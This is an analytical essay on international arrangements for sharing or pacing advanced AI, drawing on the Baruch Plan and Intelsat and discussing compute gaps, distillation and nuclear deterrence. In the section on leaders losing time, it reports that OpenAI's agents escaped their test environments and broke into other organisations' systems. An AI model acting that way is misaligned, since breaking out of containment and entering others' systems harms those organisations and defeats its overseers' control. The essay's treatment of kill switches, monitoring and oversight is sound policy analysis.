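| First step | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| When the American bombs go | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
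| Who punishes cheats | The treaty's members, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws |
| Great-power veto | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States was still making bombs. The Americans could then have withdrawn and kept the information, having given up very little. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He thought the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far Soviet atomic science had progressed or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both advantages before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspectors would also have learned where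 the Soviet atomic plants were, which would have made the plants easier to bomb.

The Soviet plan would instead have left the Americans exposed, because they would have destroyed their arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building one. OSTI, the US energy department's publications office, notes that American conventional forces were rapidly going home and that Washington saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe.

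American officials had already proposed dividing the process into stages. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, suggested that countries first exchange basic science, then admit inspectors and gradually share information about their materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses at the end. A State Department version from December allowed the parties to start one stage before finishing the previous one. Smaller stages would have reduced what each side risked at any moment, but in both versions the Americans would have given up their bombs last.

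### What historians dispute about the failure

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko would probably oppose the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and the plan went no further. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

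Historians disagree about how sincere the two sides were. According to one account, Baruch meant his plan as propaganda. Others suggest that he wanted to limit the damage if the Soviets broke their word, or to keep a role for private industry. Moscow's sincerity is also in doubt. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's files to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, prepared their position carefully. When the Americans complained that the Soviet proposals lacked international control, Molotov suggested permanent inspection bodies and Stalin approved. Holloway does not conclude that either man thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

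Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had several problems, any of which might have made them fail. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no need to give it up quickly. One historian has speculated that the next Soviet leaders might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in late 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt, however, that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough for the talks to succeed.

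The order of concessions gave each side a good reason to refuse, but it may not have caused the failure, because Stalin would probably have rejected any order that stopped the Soviet bomb. The quarrel over the veto seems to have mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of what happened in the Security Council.

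A state that leads in AI would find it even harder to convince others that it had made the last concession. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle its bombs, but a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Under some recent plans, states would avoid this problem by building the next model together.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill drafted one such plan for the research organisation Forethought. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the plan as a work in progress, with many details likely to be wrong. MacAskill modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications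 satellites.

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because they supply parts of the chip industry. The members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. One or more companies would develop the AI under contract, in training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place.

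Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them so that two thirds of the founders could unlock them.

Votes would follow ownership:

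| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States can block any major decision, since everyone else together holds only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it needs almost 15 percentage points more, which is nearly all the votes the other eight founders hold.

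The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement. Under that text, the United States could outvote all eight other founders if it won enough votes from later members. It might not need those votes, because companies can own shares but cannot vote, and the plan does not explain how to count their shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project did not count those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone.

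The rule for unlocking the weights gives the United States much less power, because each founder counts equally:

| | United States alone | Other founders without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary decision | Yes | No |
| Block a major decision (main text) | Yes | Yes, any four |
| Unlock the weights | No | Yes, any six |
| Prevent the others from unlocking them | No, it needs three allies | Yes, any four |

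Of the 84 ways to choose six founders from nine, 28 leave out the United States. Six allies could therefore unlock a model after the United States had voted against releasing it, because any six shares are enough to decrypt it. The Five Eyes countries would be one share short of unlocking a model by themselves, and the four chip countries could together block a release by withholding their shares.

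The allies would still depend on the contractor, which would probably be American. The contractor would also have its own readable copy of the weights unless the training hardware kept them locked from the start.

The plan also leaves open whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If it could, any one of nine governments could shut down a project they had all paid for. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might refuse such an arrangement, and mentions an alternative in which each founder owns a fixed part of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would probably find that easier to accept, but its allies would then have no way to stop the American chips.

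### Bargaining before the lead arrives

MacAskill expects the United States to join partly because the project would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also pressure the United States by threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or start a project of their own. Forethought admits many of these threats are far outside current politics, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. The allies would have their best chance to bargain while the United States still needed their chips.

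Other countries would have to make their concession first, giving up training frontier models to remain "in good standing". In return they would get restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would have to keep that promise after they had become much stronger, so it has the same weakness as the rising power's promises in Powell's model.

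The plan encourages China to join, but leaves it out of the founding group because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. It also treats a bigger lead over competitors as an advantage, since members could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. If China stayed outside the project, its government could easily see that lead as the threat it feared most.

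### What Intelsat's history supports

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, explains how the United States came to share control of a satellite network despite its large technical lead. It signed the first agreements with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in August 1964, two years after Congress authorised the effort. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited region it needed to reach by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

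The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points, which it could not get without some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and some technical matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

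The first agreements were temporary. European governments accepted weak terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate new ones later, by which time the Europeans expected to have caught up technically. The new terms took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and taking management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had been running it.

This is encouraging because a leading state promised to give up some control later and did so. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The United States also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build ground stations or let American companies build them. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge in their study for Forethought that the United States might be less willing to accept a similar bargain if its lead in AI grew.

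MacAskill's draft treaty would copy the temporary terms, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The allies could therefore be renegotiating just when the United States needed them least.

Intelsat is also weak evidence about agreements between enemies. The Soviet Union did not join the founding agreement and set up a small rival system in 1971. Armed forces had their own satellites, so governments could share the commercial network without sharing their most sensitive military technology. Military and commercial uses would be much harder to separate for a powerful general-purpose AI model.

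In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that a joint project might make it impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, and more members would mean more places where the technology could be stolen.

The authors replied that some spread could be good if it kept power from concentrating. They would limit membership, require strong security from members and contractors, and share only some of the information. The founders, for example, might get encrypted pieces of the weights but no readable copy. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build a rival model and publish it. These measures would help, but they would reduce what the partners receive. A government with one piece of an encrypted model has a say over its release,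 but cannot use the model unless the project lets it.

### Access or ownership

Haydn Belfield's plan for a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could give partners more than a veto. They could use models hosted by somebody else, or the partnership could send the model weights to licensed bodies in their countries.

The choice between hosted access and sending the weights decides which side has to trust the other. With hosted access, the partner makes its concessions and then relies on the host to keep the service running, as American allies had to do in 2026. If the partnership sends the weights, the United States can no longer withdraw them and relies on the licensed bodies to keep them safe. A licence lets a government punish a body that carelessly leaks a model, but the leak cannot be undone. Partners might prefer hosted access for everyday work and local weights for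 services they cannot do without.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. Companies would continue to develop AI under government rules, and investors worldwide could buy shares in those companies. If AGI made a company enormously valuable, foreign shareholders would gain too. A government that owned a large stake in its rival's leading developer would also have less reason to sabotage that developer.

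Share ownership could be easier to set up than a new international organisation, because stock markets and company law already exist. It would also let countries outside the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan buy a stake without an invitation. But poorer countries could buy few shares, and a shareholder has no right to run the model. The shares would also be secure only if the host country respected foreign property. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a country in a conflict with the United States might expect the same for its AI shares.

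### Small steps and a common measure

States could also give up an advantage in AI a little at a time, like the states in Fearon's work that trade territory in small pieces. If one party cheats, the other loses only one step. But the parties must agree on the size of a step, and there is no accepted unit for the capability of an AI model, whereas inspectors can count bombs and weigh uranium.

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These limits would need such a unit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

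Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually appear next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

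Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, and perplexity would reflect many of those improvements, whereas a count of chips would not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. A developer could also keep improving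 its models through reinforcement learning without reaching a limit based on perplexity alone. Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

Other measures could cover some of what perplexity misses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside its offices monitor these figures. Rivals would still have to decide how much weight to give each measure, and each rival would have an interest in giving less weight to the measures on which it did best.

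Publishing the figures is itself a small concession. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki accepting that OpenAI's numbers show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Wallace had made a similar complaint about asking the Soviets to reveal their uranium. In this case, though, the other side quickly reciprocated. OpenAI published its trend in November, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in early December. Going first was probably easier for OpenAI because it would have lost much less than a working model if Anthropic had stayed silent.

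The two companies are also subject to the same government. A Chinese developer would have no reason to accept their figures without a way to check them, and they would have the same doubts about the developer's figures.

A common limit also affects the leader first. If one developer reaches it a year before its rival, the leader has to stop while the rival can catch up. The rival may want that, but the leader would need to trust the rival to stop at the same point. A series of closely spaced limits would reduce the damage if the rival didn't stop, as long as someone detected the breach before the rival had passed several of them.

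### Halting together or threatening sabotage

States that cannot agree on how to share powerful AI could instead agree that nobody will build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, whoever owns it. A treaty could ban research towards superintelligence and large training runs, and let inspectors check the big data centres. No state would have to hand over a model or wait for its turn to use one. The main objection is that a halt would become harder to enforce as methods improved. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the chips, a secret project could fit into a much smaller building, and inspectors might have to search many more places.

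In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each major power would know that its rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give it dominance, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing the data centres if those failed. The paper predicts that this threat would discourage states from trying to pull far ahead. The arrangement depends on rivals recognising the right moment to act. That moment would be harder to identify than a missile launch, because a decisive improvement in AI might come from new software inside a data centre that looks unchanged. A state that waited for clear evidence could be too late, but acting on a suspicion could start a war over a project that was never going to succeed.

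## Whether equal access removes a head start

Even if an agreement gives two rivals the same model on the same day, the one with more chips can run more copies and may well build something better first, so the two might be equal only for a short time. How much that matters depends on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

### How a delay becomes a gap

If a capability doubles every *d* months, a party that is *L* months behind trails by a factor of

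2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>.

A six-month lag is therefore a factor of 4 if the capability doubles every three months, but only about 1.4 if it doubles once a year:

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 16 | 4 | 2 |

A delay written into an agreement may not stay fair if AI progress speeds up. A party might agree to receive each new model six months late while capability is doubling once a year. If progress then sped up, the same six months would leave it much further behind. This example is an illustration rather than a forecast, because progress in AI comes in jumps and developers have no agreed unit of capability.

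METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that downloadable models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. Task length for the closed models has doubled every 5.5 months, so they can finish tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or about 1.74, times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. A model 4.4 months behind it would finish about half of the tasks that take seven hours, which is long enough for much everyday work.

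Mozilla also found that task length was doubling faster for the downloadable models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, those models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates may not hold, because developers who are behind can copy what the leaders have already worked out, and they have less to copy as they get closer.

### How long leads have lasted

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well as each major downloadable model and the day that downloadable model came out. Several of the best downloadable models were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

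The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. A model shared under an agreement would fall further behind in the same way until the developer shared its successor.

Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a gap of four to six months on the public sets and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private sets may be the better guide. Dan Wang's article *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, compares countries instead and puts the leading American developers six to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones.

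A rival worried about a head start would care most about models that only the developer can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real leads are probably longer than the published ones.

A short average lag can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Ordinary customers would not have got the same results from the closed models, because the testers had switched off the outer safeguards,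 but a state with its own copy could remove them too.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was further ahead in some skills than in others. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. These figures compare each model with that trend, so they do not show how long Anthropic's rivals would need to catch up.

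The advantage in finding flaws was less clear. After Anthropic gave its partners early access, the number of serious flaws recorded among 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. In curl, a heavily checked program that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. On this evidence, a few months of exclusive access would have helped an attacker more than someone searching for flaws, although working attacks also help defenders tell real flaws from false ones.

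### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can shorten a lead by distillation, which means training their models on the answers of the leader's model. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States disrupts distillation, tightens its chip controls and keeps its lead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic sells the models that its competitors would be copying, so it would gain commercially from disrupting distillation.

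The effect of distillation is hard to separate from the effect of access to chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about China's chip industry, lists three American sources that Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the answers of American models, used for distillation. Washington and the American developers moved against all three in November. Parekh puts the resulting American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. Even if the lead grows that much, the increase will not show which source mattered most, because the restrictions came at the same time.

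Distillation works only if the follower can query the stronger model. A developer that keeps its best system private gives outsiders no outputs to train on, so the longest head starts are likely to be in unreleased models. A leader that offers hosted access therefore has a reason to limit the other party's queries.

A leader that doubts its own security has less to lose by sharing access. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying research secrets.

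### The same model on different numbers of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on Huawei's chip sales and on satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment, which indicates how much power the machines inside can use.

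Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site in China. If both sites ran the same model with equal efficiency, Colossus 2 would run about fourteen copies for each one at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

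Comparing two sites does not show how two countries compare, and national estimates depend on what the researchers count. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares total computing capacity, as do Parrack and Wang. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the output of the two chipmakers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count the electrical capacity of data centres of every kind.

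| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Data centre power, 56 GW and over 24 GW | About 2 to 1 |
| RAND | Total computing capacity, 77% and 12% of the total | About 6 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | Computing capacity | About 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI computing capacity | About 9 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | Total computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce | About 25 to 1 |

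The first ratio is so low partly because a building full of ordinary servers counts as much as an AI data centre that uses the same power. The last ratio is a poor guide to what China can use today, because China also has Nvidia chips and chips from other suppliers. A ratio between six and nine to one seems reasonable, though Everlyn and colleagues warn that published figures for China's data centres differ by a factor of fifteen.

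The shortage of chips has not stopped Chinese developers from training strong models. RAND explains that even American companies have spent only a fraction of their computing power on training. The shortage matters afterwards, when a country wants to run its models throughout the economy, try many research ideas or sell AI services abroad.

Parrack estimates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still deploy about nine times as many AI workers. The advantage could be larger if both countries used the same amount of computing power for research. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9 units and also uses 0.5 for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else, seventeen times China's 0.5.

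Running nine times as many copies of an AI gives a party less than nine times the power in some tasks. Searching software for flaws is easy to divide among copies, since each can take a different program, but deciding whether to believe a rival's offer is not. A small state that needed only a few dozen copies to run its ministries might lose little by having fewer chips than a superpower. It would lose much more if its copies had to work directly against the superpower's, as in attacking and defending computer networks.

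Sharing a model gives each party AI of the same quality, but a party with more chips can still run more of it. To equalise quantity too, the parties would have to share chips or limit how many each side used. Chips that enforce shared rules might help with this.

### Whether a lead feeds itself

More chips also help a party develop the next model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects this to create a self-reinforcing cycle that makes it steadily harder for other countries to catch up. It predicted that the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China. The lags since then support that prediction only to a limited extent, because Chinese models were still coming out a few months behind American ones in late 2026.

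Doubling a company's chips less than doubles the speed of its research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5.

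If the two companies started with the same model at the same time and then worked separately, the larger one would make as much progress in six months as the smaller one would in 11.4. After six months, the smaller company would be where the larger one had been after a little over three. That would put it nearly three months behind, about as far as Kimi K3 was at release.

A lead is more self-reinforcing if each new model speeds up research on the next. But improvements also get harder to find, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a developer needs six months for its first new model, and each model doubles the speed of its research. If each improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find as the last, the second model takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. If each is three times as hard, the second model takes 9 months and the third 13.5.

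In the first case, a rival that followed the same path six months later would always be six months behind. But it would be one model behind when the leader finished its first, and two models behind a year later. The effect of the lag would grow, as it does in the earlier table when *d* gets shorter.

AI could cause such an acceleration by writing code and running experiments, even if people still decide what to try. Parrack thinks it has become increasingly useful in AI research. IFP, a Washington policy institute, cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

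Leaders can also lose time. Parrack reports that OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. A setback like that could use up much of a three-month lead. A party that felt safe enough to work more slowly might lose less time to accidents, which is one reason sharing could set the leader back less than it feared.

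### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A state far ahead in AI still could not dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival that could destroy its cities in retaliation. Patell and Guest therefore say that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects it to compress decades of military research into a few years. Better sensors might then find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and improved defences might shoot down any remaining missiles. On this view, a head start of a few months could matter a great deal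 because progress would be so fast.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would let a country attack a nuclear rival without facing retaliation. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of the rival's weapons at nearly the same moment, and it could not rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and the oceans are vast. The defender can also use decoys, jam sensors, move its launchers and keep several separate ways of sending orders to its forces. Missile defences have to stop nearly every incoming missile, while the other side can add more missiles and decoys.

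An attack would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every launcher. In a hypothetical case where a rival has 100 separate launchers and each independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that none survives is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.9% for each launcher brings that chance to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. An attacker that could disable the rival's whole command system might not need to find every launcher, but if that failed, nearly all of them might survive.

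A network of underwater sensors or a large missile defence would also take time to build. It would need factories, ships and tests, and the rival could watch much of the construction and respond. The leads measured so far would be too short for such a programme unless AI also made building much faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. A cyberattack is the more likely danger from a short lead because it needs no factories, but nuclear commanders can isolate their most important systems and keep older ones as backups. On present evidence the doubters have the stronger case, and Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates that also finds a decisive advantage unlikely.

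A lead in AI could still give a state better intelligence, faster economic growth and an advantage in conventional war, even without a successful nuclear first strike. Equal access would reduce these advantages but not remove them as long as one side had many more chips. Equal access might do more to preserve nuclear deterrence. An attacker has to find nearly every launcher because the defender needs only a few to survive, so a party with far fewer chips could still use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own forces and repair them.
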